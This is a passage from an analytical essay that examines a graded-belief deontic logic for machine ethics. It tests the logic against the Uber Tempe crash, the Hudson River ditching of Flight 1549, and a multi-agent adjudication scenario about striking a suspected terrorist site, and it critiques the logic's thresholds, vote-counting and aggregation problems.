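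At t₁, r₂'s own evidence is only one radar detection and one lidar detection, 0.4 seconds apart. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved about half a metre between them. To conclude that she was moving, r₂ would need the two sensors to agree on an object's position to within much less than that, or it could use the speed the radar estimated at t₀. But in the proof, r₂ believes at t₀ that she is stationary.

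Only one premise, that she did not perceive the car, is about another person's mind. Such premises are one of the group's main reasons for using a cognitive calculus, and they can be useful in traffic. For example, Giancola and colleagues describe a driver who wants to merge, sees the driver behind the gap flash their headlights, and infers that the other driver has seen them and intends to let them in.

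In Tempe, however, the premise that the pedestrian had not seen the car is hard to support from sensor data, and relying on it could have done harm. Video shows her looking towards the car about a second before the collision. A reasoner that took this as evidence that she had seen the car would have lost that premise of its argument for braking. The NTSB could not determine whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her. A pedestrian who sees a car does not always get out of its way, so the argument for braking should not depend on her not having seen it.

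The levels in r₁'s argument could be better used to mark a default assumption. When lidar first detected the woman, Uber's software could not determine her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. Recording that assumption as "more likely than not stationary" treats a lack of information as weak evidence that she was stationary. If r₁ instead believed at level 0 that she was stationary, its conclusion about braking would also have level 0, and any argument for braking with a positive level would defeat it. A "speed unknown" flag could serve the same purpose if the software had a rule for responding to it.

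### What Giancola and colleagues ran

They ran only simplified versions of the two arguments in ShadowProver, without the graded machinery, which they had not yet built. ShadowProver proved r₁'s version in 0.35 seconds and r₂'s in 0.32 seconds. They did not test the reasoners on the crash data or in a driving simulator, and they assumed that adjudication would take negligible time.

According to the paper, the car would have had 4.85 seconds to prevent the collision. This is the 5.2 seconds between the first lidar detection and the impact, minus the 0.35 seconds for the slower proof. The calculation assumes that both proofs run at the same time and that turning sensor data into formulas takes no time.

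Even so, the proposal has weaker points than its timing. With 4.85 seconds left, the car was about 300 feet from impact. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the software could brake, it needed roughly 135 feet to stop from 44 mph. ShadowProver could have taken about three seconds to decide and still left the car room to stop. If it had decided early, braking at a little over 2 m/s² would have been enough, far below the limit at which action suppression began.

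A busy street would be more demanding. At a third of a second per proof, one prover could assess about three objects each second, and it would have to reassess them as they moved.

### Keeping the track without a logic of belief

The two reasoners reach different conclusions because only r₂ keeps the woman's past positions. If r₁ kept them too, both would argue for braking, and if neither did, both would argue against it. In either case the adjudicator would have no disagreement to resolve, so the whole gain in this example comes from keeping the past positions.

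Uber made that change after the crash without using a logic of belief. Its new software kept an object's past positions when the classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber then ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber concluded that this would have prevented the crash.

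The company ran this test itself, and the test does not isolate the effect of keeping the track because the new version contained other changes. But it used real sensor data, whereas the 4.85-second figure depends on premises that Giancola and colleagues wrote.

Volvo's standard braking system might also have been enough. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although it started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact.

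One could reply that designers do not know in advance which components will fail, so a car should have several reasoners that work differently. The investigators also wanted more layers of redundancy. But a backup such as Volvo's can brake without an adjudicator first having to favor it over the main system. An adjudicator that follows the stronger belief would let a confident but mistaken reasoner overrule a less confident one that had detected the danger.

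Giancola and colleagues also argue that explicit arguments would make it clearer which component was to blame after an accident, but the investigators found the fault from ordinary recorded data. A proof containing the line "the object is stationary" might have helped them find it faster, which would be a smaller benefit than the one claimed.

### A collision that is only 20 per cent likely

A more general problem, already visible in the green-light example, is that the adjudicator compares levels of belief but ignores what happens if the beliefs are wrong. This does no harm in the Tempe example, because the stronger belief also favours the safer action, but in other cases it could easily favour the more dangerous one.

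Suppose a car has a 20 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian if it continues, and braking would certainly prevent the collision. Let braking when there was no danger have a cost of 1, and let a collision have a cost of 100. The expected costs are:

- Continue: 0.2 × 100 = 20.
- Brake: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, because the braking turns out to be needless 80 per cent of the time.

The car should brake. In 100 such situations, always braking would cause 80 needless stops, while always continuing would cause 20 collisions.

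If the adjudicator follows the stronger belief, it makes the opposite choice. Giancola and colleagues do not assign percentages to their levels, but a 20 per cent chance cannot count as "more likely than not". The car therefore believes at a positive level that there will be no collision. By the same steps as in r₁'s argument, it concludes that it does not need to brake, and no argument for braking has positive strength. The adjudicator would not choose braking until a collision was more likely than not, although with these costs braking is the better choice whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent.

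The AI textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty* makes the same point with seat belts. Someone who assumes they won't have an accident has no reason to wear one, and someone who assumes they will have one stays at home. Wearing a seat belt makes sense only to a person who takes the possibility of an accident seriously without assuming it will happen. Slowing down gently for an unidentified object is a similar precaution, but neither r₁ nor r₂ supports it.

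### A duty to brake on weak evidence

The best reply is that the premises are at fault. In both arguments, the conclusion about braking gets the same level of belief as the claim about a collision. But a driver can be certain that she needs to brake even if she thinks a collision is unlikely, because she knows she has a duty not to take the risk.

The calculus has an operator for duties, but neither proof uses it. "Needs to brake" is an ordinary predicate, like "is stationary", so the proofs contain no ethical reasoning of the kind for which the group developed DCEC. A different version could include a duty to brake whenever the car's level of belief in a collision is −2 ("unlikely") or higher. The language allows this because beliefs can appear inside the circumstance of an obligation. The designer would also need a rule that lets the car form beliefs about its own levels of belief. The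 car could then be certain that it had a weak belief in danger, and that certainty would trigger the duty.

This would make the car brake in the 20 per cent example, and it fits the law better than the original arguments do. Arizona prohibited the woman from crossing where she did, but it also required drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway", and that duty applies even when a collision is less likely than not.

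The logic does not determine how strong a belief must be to trigger braking, and the threshold is hard to choose. If it is too high, the car ignores serious risks, but if it is too low, the car keeps braking for plastic bags and other drivers may run into it. Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash, other vehicles hit Uber's test cars from behind 25 times while the cars were driving themselves. That figure does not show how often needless braking was the cause. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

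To choose a trigger, a designer has to estimate the harms and decide which level covers a chance of about 1 per cent. The right trigger also depends on the traffic. If a lorry is following closely, needless hard braking might have a harm of 50 instead of 1. With the same 20 per cent chance of a collision, the expected harm of braking hard would be at least 0.8 × 50 = 40, compared with 20 for continuing, so the car should look for a gentler way to slow down or steer away. A duty that depends only on the level of belief in a collision would make the car brake hard in both cases.

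## The ditching of US Airways Flight 1549: choosing an action under an obligation

A duty may specify only a result, such as keeping passengers alive, rather than an action, such as braking a car. The agent then has to work out which action is most likely to achieve that result. In 2020, Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu took up this problem with Carlos Varela, a computer scientist who had worked on flight paths for aircraft that lose thrust. They asked how an artificial agent can maximize the likelihood that its actions satisfy an obligation when its ethically relevant beliefs may contradict each other. Their answer, which they published again as a book chapter in 2022, combines graded belief, the comparison of arguments and a planning program.

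The deontic cognitive event calculus with graded belief has been applied to US Airways Flight 1549, the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009. The pilots' duty was obvious and they knew where their aircraft was, but they did not know which landing the people on board would survive. The case therefore tests how graded belief handles uncertain outcomes more than how it handles uncertain perception.

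### Three and a half minutes

The flight, an Airbus A320 with 150 passengers and five crew, took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York on 15 January 2009. About two minutes later, it hit a flock of Canada geese at 2,818 feet above the ground, about 4.5 miles from one of LaGuardia's runways, and both engines lost almost all thrust. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) uses data from the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

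| Seconds after the bird strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | The captain reports the loss of thrust and says he is turning back towards LaGuardia. |
| 54 | The controller offers LaGuardia's runway 13. The captain declines and says they may end up in the Hudson. |
| 95 | The controller offers runway 4. The captain doubts that they can reach any runway, but asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. |
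| 120 | The captain tells the passengers to brace for impact. |
| 130 | The controller offers runway 1 at Teterboro. The captain says they can't do it, and then that they will be in the Hudson. |
| 162 | The controller mentions Newark Airport, about seven miles away. |
| 212 | The aircraft touches down on the river. |

Everyone survived, though five people had serious injuries and 95 had minor ones.

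The captain later told investigators that returning to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he fell short. He rejected Teterboro as "too far away, too low, and too slow", and considered the river the only other place "long enough, smooth enough, and wide enough". He was confident he could land on water successfully.

The NTSB credited the survival of everyone on board partly to the crew's decisions, but also to nearby rescuers and equipment for long flights over water, neither of which the captain had arranged. The aircraft happened to carry the equipment, although this route did not require it.

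### What the simulators showed

Investigators used flight simulators to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. They discarded five runs because of bad data or malfunctions and kept 15 in which pilots tried to land at an airport after losing thrust.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
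| Total | 15 | 8 |

In these runs the pilots knew what was going to happen and turned towards the airport at once. The investigators also tried a return to runway 13 after a 35-second delay, but it failed. The delay allowed for the time a real crew needs to recognise how much thrust it has lost and decide what to do.

One failed run is weak evidence, but figures in the airline's checklist suggest why a delay matters. An A320 gliding at its best speed loses about 1,600 feet a minute and covers up to 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet it descends. In 35 seconds it therefore loses more than 900 feet of height, or about 2.3 miles of gliding distance. The captain's delay was probably longer than that, since 54 seconds passed before he first rejected LaGuardia.

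Whether LaGuardia was a good choice depended on how soon the pilot turned back. Most people would call a successful return to runway 13 "likely" given five successes in seven attempts, but that rate applied only if the pilot turned immediately.

### The decision as a derivation

One can write the decision in IDCEC with an automated copilot, a, as the agent. Its obligation is O(a, t, φ, χ), where φ is the circumstance that both engines have lost thrust and χ is the result that everyone on board survives.

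This already departs from the older language. In the version of DCEC taught to students in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola 2019), the last slot of an obligation always contains an action by the agent itself. For the likelihood of success to matter, the obligation must concern an outcome, and the designer must remove DCEC's schema under which agents always carry out their intentions.

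Let safe(x) mean that everyone would survive if the plane headed for x now. The derivation below uses the 2024 schemata and is set 54 seconds after the bird strike, just after the controller offered runway 13. Its premises and their levels are illustrative and do not come from the group.

1. P(a, t, h), where h states the aircraft's height, speed and distance from LaGuardia.
2. B⁴(a, t, h), from line 1 by the perception rule.
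3. B³(a, t, h → ¬reach(LaGuardia)). The designer enters this premise, which means that an unpowered A320 in such a position will fall short of the runway.
4. B³(a, t, ¬reach(LaGuardia)), from lines 2 and 3 by the weakest-link rule.
5. B⁴(a, t, ¬reach(LaGuardia) → ¬safe(LaGuardia)), also entered by the designer.
6. B³(a, t, ¬safe(LaGuardia)), from lines 4 and 5 by the weakest-link rule.

The controller's offer supports an argument for the opposite conclusion:

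7. S(c, a, t₀, open(LaGuardia)), where c is the controller and t₀ is a moment before t.
8. B¹(a, t, open(LaGuardia)), from line 7 by the rule for reports.
9. B²(a, t, open(LaGuardia) → safe(LaGuardia)). The designer enters this premise on the ground that aircraft so close to an open runway can normally land on it.
10. B¹(a, t, safe(LaGuardia)), from lines 8 and 9 by the weakest-link rule.

Line 6 (level 3) conflicts with line 10 (level 1) and prevails because its level is higher. A similar argument rules out Teterboro. For the river, the copilot perceives a long, wide and smooth stretch of water (level 4) and has a premise that people will survive a ditching on such a stretch (level 2), so it concludes at level 2 that the river is safe. The river is now the only site the copilot believes to be safe, and the captain chose it too.

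The conflict is rather artificial, because it depends on line 9. The controller knew which runways were free but not how far the aircraft could glide, and a careful designer would not infer a safe landing from a free runway. Without line 9 there is no conflict, and the copilot still rejects LaGuardia. Line 3 matters much more, because it contains the answer to the question the pilots had to settle. The calculus can draw a conclusion from that answer, but producing the answer requires a model of how the aircraft glides.

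The group's definition of inconsistency covers conflicts of this kind. Two arguments are inconsistent if one can deduce a contradiction from their combined statements, even if their conclusions are not direct opposites.

Beliefs in a cockpit can also conflict when the instruments disagree. Giancola and Bringsjord (2020), in *Reasoning with Inconsistency*, describe a flight on which a faulty sensor made one pilot's display show the nose too high, while the other pilot's display and the backup instruments agreed with each other. A function that normally compares the readings was off, and the pilot with the bad display concluded that he needed to point the aircraft down. They suggest that an automated reasoner could detect that two sources agree against one and send the good readings to the faulty display, and they present a solution in Pollock's program OSCAR. IDCEC's perception rule would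 not reach this result on its own, because agreement between two readings does not raise a belief's level.

### Ranking landing sites

ShadowAdjudicator settles whether a given site is safe by comparing arguments. Choosing between sites is a different task, because "LaGuardia is safe" and "the river is safe" do not contradict each other and could both be true or both be false. None of the four printed schemata compares actions, so the agent needs another rule. The simplest one that fits the group's aim is to choose the available action for which the agent has the highest level of belief, after adjudication, that it will satisfy the obligation.

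This rule improves on the adjudicator for the Tempe crash, which acted only on conclusions that were more likely than not. Suppose the copilot finds it "unlikely" (level −2) that people would survive a landing on the river and "overwhelmingly unlikely" (level −3) that they would survive a return to LaGuardia. Neither landing is likely to succeed, but the rule still selects the river. An agent in an emergency has to act, and it should choose the option most likely to succeed even if every option will probably fail.

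The rule does not resolve ties, and one could easily have arisen for Flight 1549. The proofs about the Tempe crash took about a third of a second each. A copilot that reasoned that fast and quickly recognised how much thrust the engines had lost might have turned back early enough for its flight to resemble the simulator runs with no delay. The designer could then reasonably have rated a safe return to runway 13 "likely". If the river was also rated "likely", both sites would have had level 2.

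The tie could hide a real difference, since each level covers a wide range of chances. A site with a 70 per cent chance of success and one with an 85 per cent chance might both be "likely". A designer could add more levels, but someone would then have to judge which level fits each landing. The designer could instead break ties with a second duty, such as not endangering people on the ground. That duty would favour the river over an approach across a dense city, which seems right in this case. But if it only breaks ties, it has no influence when one site is rated even one level more likely to succeed.

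The copilot also has to account for the passage of time. If it believes at the bird strike that LaGuardia is safe, it will still believe this half a minute later, because a rule carries beliefs forward unless a new argument defeats them. The designer can avoid this by making safety depend on the moment of the turn, as in safe(LaGuardia, t), and by having the copilot reassess it as the aircraft descends. The copilot should also assess safety for a turn made when it expects to finish reasoning, since the aircraft keeps losing height while the prover runs.

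Agreeing with the captain is therefore not enough to show that the copilot reasoned well. The river was probably the right choice for a person who took most of a minute to assess the damage, but a machine that decided within a few seconds might have had a good chance of reaching a runway. The simulations do not include delays between zero and 35 seconds, so they do not show whether it would have.

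### From the chosen site to a plan

The copilot needs a plan for landing on the river as well as a belief that it is safe. The group generates this plan with Spectra, a planner that Govindarajulu released in 2017. Spectra follows the pattern of STRIPS, a 1971 planning method in which each action has preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. Many later planners of this kind restrict a state to a list of simple facts, but Spectra, like the original STRIPS, allows more complex logical formulas and uses a theorem prover to check whether an action's preconditions hold.

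A simple plan for the ditching might have four steps.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Glide to the river | the river is a safe site | the aircraft is low over the river |
| Extend the flaps | the aircraft is low over the river | the aircraft is ready to ditch |
| Touch down | the aircraft is ready to ditch | the aircraft is floating |
| Evacuate | the aircraft is floating | everyone is off the aircraft |

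The first precondition comes from the adjudicated belief, which links the two programs. But a planner of this kind treats a goal as either reached or not reached, and an action's effects as guaranteed. The plan would be the same whether the copilot believed a site to be safe at level 2 or at level 4. The plan does not include the level unless the designer records it separately.

A likelihood level could attach to a belief about the world, such as the belief that the runway is within gliding range, or to a belief that a whole plan will succeed. The copilot needs the second kind to maximise the likelihood of meeting its obligation, because people can die even if the aircraft reaches the runway. The predicate safe(x) in the derivation concerns the success of a whole plan, but the designer enters most of its content in a single premise about ditching.

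The NTSB found that the ditching was much less predictable than the table suggests. The A320's ditching certification assumed that the aircraft would meet the water at about half a degree below the horizontal. In 12 usable simulator runs without thrust, 11 touched down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. An Airbus test pilot, using a special technique, flew the only run that came close to the target. Flight 1549 touched down at 3.4 degrees, which damaged the rear fuselage and made the rafts at the back unavailable. A planner that treated the certified angle as a guaranteed effect would have planned an evacuation through all the exits with rafts, including two that the crew could not use.

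To grade a whole plan, the copilot could attach a level to the effect of each step and combine them by the weakest-link rule, but this again does not account for accumulated doubt. The captain said that before committing to a runway, he had to be sure that he would land neither short nor long, could line up with it, could stay on it, and would descend slowly enough to avoid a fatal impact or a fire. If those four conditions were independent and each was 80 per cent likely, the chance of meeting them all would be about 41 per cent, but the weakest-link rule would grade a plan of four "likely" steps as "likely".

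ShadowAdjudicator was still new when the group first published the case, and Giancola and Bringsjord called it "nascent" in September 2020. The two programs automate the search for arguments and for a plan, but the designer still has to supply the obligation, the general premises about gliding and ditching, and the description of each action. Someone or something also has to put the river on the list of sites. The group credits its artificial agent with some creativity in coming up with the Hudson as a landing area, but leaves a precise account of that creativity for other work. This is a large omission, because thinking of the river was arguably harder than comparing it with two airports.

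### A likelier landing with a deadlier failure

Better estimates of success would not solve a further problem, which comes from the aim of maximising the likelihood that an obligation is met. Suppose that the copilot has exact probabilities and two options:

- A return to the runway has an 80 per cent chance of saving all 155 people and a 20 per cent chance of killing all of them.
- A landing on the river has a 70 per cent chance of saving everyone and a 30 per cent chance that ten people drown.

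If the obligation is that everyone survives, the copilot is more likely to meet it by returning to the runway. But the expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 155 = 31 for the runway and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the river. Most people would surely choose the river. The copilot chooses wrongly because its obligation is all or nothing, so ten deaths count as no better than 155.

The choice also depends on how the designer words the obligation. Changing what the copilot ought to ensure from "everyone survives" to "at least 145 people survive" reverses the decision, because the river is then certain to satisfy the obligation, while the runway still has only an 80 per cent chance.

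A designer could list several obligations in order of importance, for example to save at least 145 people first and then to save everyone. This works for the two options above, but it rules out accepting a small loss on the first obligation for a large gain on the second. DCEC's language can represent the size of a harm. The version that Bringsjord and Giancola present includes a function called "payoff", which assigns a number to an agent's performing an action at a given moment, but none of the 15 rules of inference listed with it uses that function. IDCEC's levels cannot simply be multiplied by payoffs, because "likely" has no fixed numerical value.

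The captain's remark about an irrevocable choice raises a related difficulty. While he was high enough, he could start a turn towards LaGuardia and still be able to reach the river, which is close to what he did. At some point on the way back, the river would have been out of reach. A sensible plan would therefore include a condition, such as "turn back, but head for the river if the aircraft is below a certain height at a certain point". A fixed sequence of actions cannot express this, so the copilot would have to replan every few seconds, and the levels for each site would have to reflect which alternatives remained open after each step.

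### How much belief a duty requires

Before the copilot compares landing sites, it has to recognise that it is in the circumstance to which the obligation applies. DCEC's schema for turning a duty into an intention requires the agent to believe that it is in circumstance φ. In a graded calculus, the designer has to decide how strongly. One version of the schema, for an agent that is certain of the duty itself, would be:

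from Bˢ(a, t, φ), B⁵(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), where s ≥ k, derive K(a, t, I(a, t, χ))

The number k is the lowest level of belief at which the duty produces an intention. IDCEC's rules for percepts and reports give some values of k a definite meaning:

- If k is 5, nothing that the agent perceives can trigger the duty, because percepts only reach level 4.
- If k is 4, the agent has to perceive the circumstance, or infer it from premises that are all at least as strong as a percept.
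- If k is 1, a report from anyone is enough.

No single value suits every duty, as the crew's behaviour shows. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, about ten seconds after the bird strike. The checklist puts that step after roughly a minute of failed attempts to restart the engines, since Airbus wrote it for failures above 20,000 feet. Starting the generator would do little harm if the engines recovered, so it made sense at the first signs of trouble. The captain ordered the flaps out only at 153 seconds, when the first officer reported that the latest attempt at a restart had failed. Flaps add drag and shorten the glide, so extending them too early could have been dangerous.

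The belief behind these decisions was uncertain as well. At 74 seconds the captain said the left engine was recovering slightly, and about a minute later the first officer was still asking whether it was producing power. Suppose an automated copilot had a duty to prepare for ditching if the engines would not restart, with k set at 4. It could not perceive that the engines would never restart, only infer it from the failed attempts. If the premise linking those attempts to permanent failure had level 3, the duty would never have applied. With k at 1, the copilot would have begun preparing much earlier, possibly after a single failed attempt.

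If the designer has probabilities, the threshold follows from the same arithmetic as the decision to brake. Let c be the harm done by acting needlessly and b the harm that the action prevents when it is needed. The agent should act when the probability of φ is above c / (b + c). For the generator, c is close to zero, so the duty should apply even if the agent finds φ unlikely, which means k should be negative.

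However, negative thresholds can create conflicting duties. Suppose the copilot has a duty to prepare for ditching if the engines will not restart (φ), with threshold k₁, and a duty to fly on to an airport if they will restart (¬φ), with threshold k₂. It cannot do both. If the copilot believes φ at level s, it believes ¬φ at level −s, so both duties apply when s is at least k₁ and −s is at least k₂. This can happen only if k₁ + k₂ is zero or less, so the designer can prevent the conflict by choosing thresholds that add up to more than zero.

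If preparing for ditching has a threshold of −2, for example, flying on needs a threshold of at least 3. The copilot would then prepare to ditch even when it rated a restart as likely, and would fly on only when it rated a restart as overwhelmingly likely. This cautious policy may well be right at 2,800 feet, where there is little time to correct a mistake. At 30,000 feet, with perhaps twenty minutes of gliding left, it would make the crew prepare for ditching long before they had to, so the designer would need a different pair of thresholds for each height.

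## Conflicting reports from several artificial agents

Many artificial agents, unlike an automated copilot with its own instruments, will have to act on what other agents tell them. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) imagine an adjudicator that hears from one agent that φ holds, from a second that φ does not hold, and from a third that one should believe neither claim, but that something else, ψ, is likely. The adjudicator still has to solve an ethical problem, often before better information arrives. The reporting agents may also be repeating what others told them.

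DCEC's rule for reports gives the hearer only a belief about what the speaker believes. Bringsjord and colleagues adapt S, the 2017 system of strength factors, so that an adjudicator can turn several such beliefs into one graded belief about the matter itself. In effect, the adjudicator compares how many agents take each side.

### Ethical problems and their solutions

An ethical problem, in their definition, asks whether an ethical principle ρ approves of an action α by agent a at time t, given background knowledge Γ and a situation Σ:

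Γ ∪ Σ ⊢ ρ(a, α, t)?

The principle can come from any ethical theory that a designer can write as a formula. A utilitarian principle might make an action obligatory if and only if it produces more happiness than any alternative. The designer splits ρ into clauses ρ₁, …, ρₖ, such that ρ holds if and only if every clause does. Each reporting agent has a set of beliefs, each a clause or the negation of one. An agent's beliefs may contradict each other, which allows for faulty sensors. The problem is to compute from these sets what the adjudicator ought to believe about ρ.

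The third agent in their opening example does not fit this definition, which has no way to represent "likely". The agent's report that ψ is likely can enter the problem only after someone translates it into a position on one of the clauses.

The adjudicator's own belief in a statement φ can have four levels:

- Level 1: the adjudicator believes that at least one other agent believes φ.
- Level 2: φ has level 1, and believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgment.
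- Level 3: φ has level 2, and believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ.
- Level 4: the adjudicator believes that every agent believes φ.

In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put the two comparisons in the opposite order, so "level 2" refers to different beliefs in the two systems. The meaning of "more reasonable" has also changed. Other things being equal, the adjudicator now finds φ more reasonable than ψ if it believes that more agents believe φ than ψ.

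The formula meant to express this makes believing φ at least as reasonable as believing ¬φ if, for every agent that believes ¬φ, there is an agent that believes φ. It does not count agents, so a single believer can match any number of opponents. If 99 agents believe ¬φ and one believes φ, both statements reach level 3. The obvious fix is to require a different believer for each opponent, which turns the comparison into a vote. Voting is common in systems with redundant parts. *How to choose adjudication function in distributive cognition?* names majority voting and averaging as the usual ways to reduce several outputs to one.

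### Four scans of an old hospital

In the scenario, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians. The squad is considering destroying the building, but civilians may still be inside. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, which Bringsjord and colleagues here split into five clauses. The two relevant clauses require that the action's net benefit exceed a positive amount γ (ρ₂) and that its bad effects not be a means to the good ones (ρ₅).

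They treat every clause except ρ₂ as settled. The net benefit is γ if people inside are planning an attack and no civilians are there, 0 if nobody inside is planning an attack, and −γ if there are any civilians inside. (A benefit of exactly γ does not exceed γ, so ρ₂ presumably means "at least γ".) The reports then arrive in this order:

1. A high-altitude drone detects nobody. It knows that its scanner is state of the art, so it concludes that the building is empty. Destroying an empty building would achieve nothing, and the adjudicator infers that this drone believes ¬ρ₂.
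2. A low-altitude drone scans someone walking through a doorway. A bug makes it believe that the person is both inside and not inside, and the adjudicator infers that it withholds judgment on ρ₂.
3. A soldier's wall-penetrating radar detects two people near a desk who seem to be assembling a weapon. The radar agent concludes that they are planning an attack and are not civilians, so it believes ρ₂.
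4. The squad patches the low-altitude drone and sends it back. Through a window, it sees that the men are civilians and that the "weapon" is a car engine. It now believes ¬ρ₂.

Bringsjord and colleagues give a strength only to the adjudicator's belief about ρ₂, not to the individual reports, and they track that strength for ¬ρ₂. The last two columns below show the results of a strict count, in which the "more reasonable" side is the one that more agents take.

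| Time | Agents believing ¬ρ₂ / believing ρ₂ / withholding | Published level of ¬ρ₂ | Counted level of ¬ρ₂ | Counted level of ρ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 1 / 0 / 0 | 3 | 3 | none |
| t₂ | 1 / 0 / 1 | 2 | 1 | none |
| t₃ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t₄ | 2 / 1 / 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

At t₄ the adjudicator believes at level 3 that ρ₂ fails. Destroying the building therefore does not comply with the doctrine, and the adjudicator cannot approve it. Withholding approval is right if the patched drone saw correctly.

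The published level of ¬ρ₂ at t₂ does not follow from the definitions. One agent believes ¬ρ₂ and one withholds. If "more reasonable" requires more than a tie, ¬ρ₂ stays at level 1. If a tie is enough, ¬ρ₂ reaches level 2, but it also reaches level 3, because nobody believes ρ₂. Counting ties would put ¬ρ₂ at level 3 throughout, so the strict count fits the other rows better.

Under the strict count, however, ρ₂ rises from level 1 to level 2 at t₄, when the low-altitude drone switches from withholding judgment to opposing the strike. This is odd, because the drone's opposition ought to weaken the case for the strike. The level rises because level 2 requires only that believers outnumber withholders, and the drone was the only withholder.

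The drone's bug raises a separate problem because, under the closure rule, the drone's contradictory belief would lead it to believe both ρ₂ and ¬ρ₂, whereas an agent that withholds judgment believes neither. The adjudicator uses unspecified background information to conclude that the drone withholds judgment. This is a sensible way to treat a broken sensor, but someone has to build this treatment into the adjudicator and keep the closure rule from overriding it.

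### A majority that contradicts itself

The two agents that outvote the radar at t₄ disagree with each other. The high-altitude drone believes that nobody is inside the building, and the patched drone believes that civilians are. The adjudicator counts them together because both beliefs imply ¬ρ₂. But the radar and the patched drone agree that there are people inside, which is good evidence that the high-altitude drone missed them. Without the high-altitude drone's report, the vote would be tied at level 2, with one agent believing ρ₂ and the other believing ¬ρ₂, so the majority against the strike depends on a report that the other two agents contradict.

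A better argument against the strike would use only the patched drone's observation. The drone saw what the radar had mistaken for a weapon, so its report both contradicts the radar's report and explains the error. An adjudicator could use this explanation only if it examined the arguments instead of counting how many agents hold each belief.

Clause ρ₅ also deserves more attention. Bringsjord and colleagues list loss of life among the possible bad effects, and say that prior knowledge can settle whether the bad effects are a means to the good. If the squad prevents the attack by killing its planners, their deaths seem clearly to be the means. The group's earlier program refused to push a person in front of a trolley for this reason. One could reply that the deaths of attackers do not count as a bad effect, or that the aim is only to destroy their weapons. A designer would have to choose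 one of these replies before ρ₂ became relevant.

The paper sets no minimum level of belief in ρ₂ for permitting a strike. If the squad had used only the radar, one agent would have believed ρ₂ and none would have opposed it or withheld judgment. The adjudicator would then have believed ρ₂ at level 3, the same level as its eventual verdict against the strike, and two men with a car engine might have died. A 51 to 49 majority would also produce level 3.

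The risk is realistic. *Above the law* (2023) describes an American drone strike near Kabul's airport on 29 August 2021, six weeks after the adjudication paper came out. US forces believed that a white Toyota carried a bomb for an attack on them, but the car had no connection to terrorism. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

A designer could require level 4 for permission to destroy the building and a much lower level for a decision to hold off. A single mistaken report would then be less dangerous, although one broken sensor could also block a justified strike. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against setting a single threshold for the certainty an attacker needs, partly because armed forces do not choose targets that way in practice. They would probably find even an asymmetric pair of levels too rigid.

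### What ShadowProver proved

Bringsjord and colleagues gave ShadowProver four problems, one for each report. In each, it worked out what the adjudicator should believe about the reporting agent's view of ρ₂.

| Agent | Time taken (seconds) |
|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | 3.52 |
| Low-altitude drone, faulty | 3.82 |
| Radar | 2.88 |
| Low-altitude drone, patched | 2.87 |

The proofs took about 13 seconds in total, which is fast enough when a squad has time to patch a drone between scans. Each one took roughly ten times as long as the proofs about the Tempe crash, so the same method would be too slow in traffic.

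The timings do not include the comparison of levels. Bringsjord and colleagues claim to have implemented only part of the reasoning, and they had not built it into a robot's operating system or a physical robot. They wrote the percepts themselves rather than using data from a drone or radar.

### Arrow's theorem and combined judgments

The most technical objection that Bringsjord and colleagues raise to their own work is based on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that, with three or more options, any method that combines individual rankings into a group ranking and satisfies a few mild conditions must make one individual a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. A critic might conclude that a fair adjudicator is impossible.

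They reply that their agents report statements and arguments, whereas Arrow's theorem is about preferences. This is a good reply, but they confuse matters by adding that the adjudicator is "essentially" a dictator, though a benevolent one that listens. Arrow's dictator is one of the voters, and the adjudicator does not vote. The hospital case also has only two options, ρ₂ and ¬ρ₂, and majority voting between two options avoids Arrow's problem.

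Similar theorems about combining judgments are a more serious threat, and the method runs into the difficulty behind them once agents disagree about two clauses. Suppose that everyone accepts the other three clauses of the doctrine, and that agents A, B and C report as follows:

| Agent | ρ₂ | ρ₅ | The whole principle, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | holds | holds | holds |
| B | holds | fails | fails |
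| C | fails | holds | fails |
| Majority | holds | holds | fails |

Two agents believe each clause and one opposes it, so the adjudicator believes each clause at level 3 and concludes that the action is permissible. But two of the three agents believe that ρ fails, so the adjudicator also believes at level 3 that the action is not permissible. The hospital scenario avoids this contradiction only because a single clause is in dispute.

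Bringsjord and colleagues answer that their agents must support each claim with a valid argument, and that the adjudicator may disregard a claim if another agent has a competing argument of higher likelihood. That could resolve the conflict among A, B and C if one of them had a much better argument than the others. They say this is the case in the hospital scenario, but the four levels they define depend only on how many agents hold each belief, so the method they describe in their reply is better than the one they define.

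*Judgement aggregation in multi-agent argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2015) studies how to combine several agents' opinions about which conflicting arguments to accept, reject or leave undecided. Bringsjord and colleagues fairly criticise this approach for ignoring the internal structure of arguments, but the same criticism applies to their own likelihood levels.

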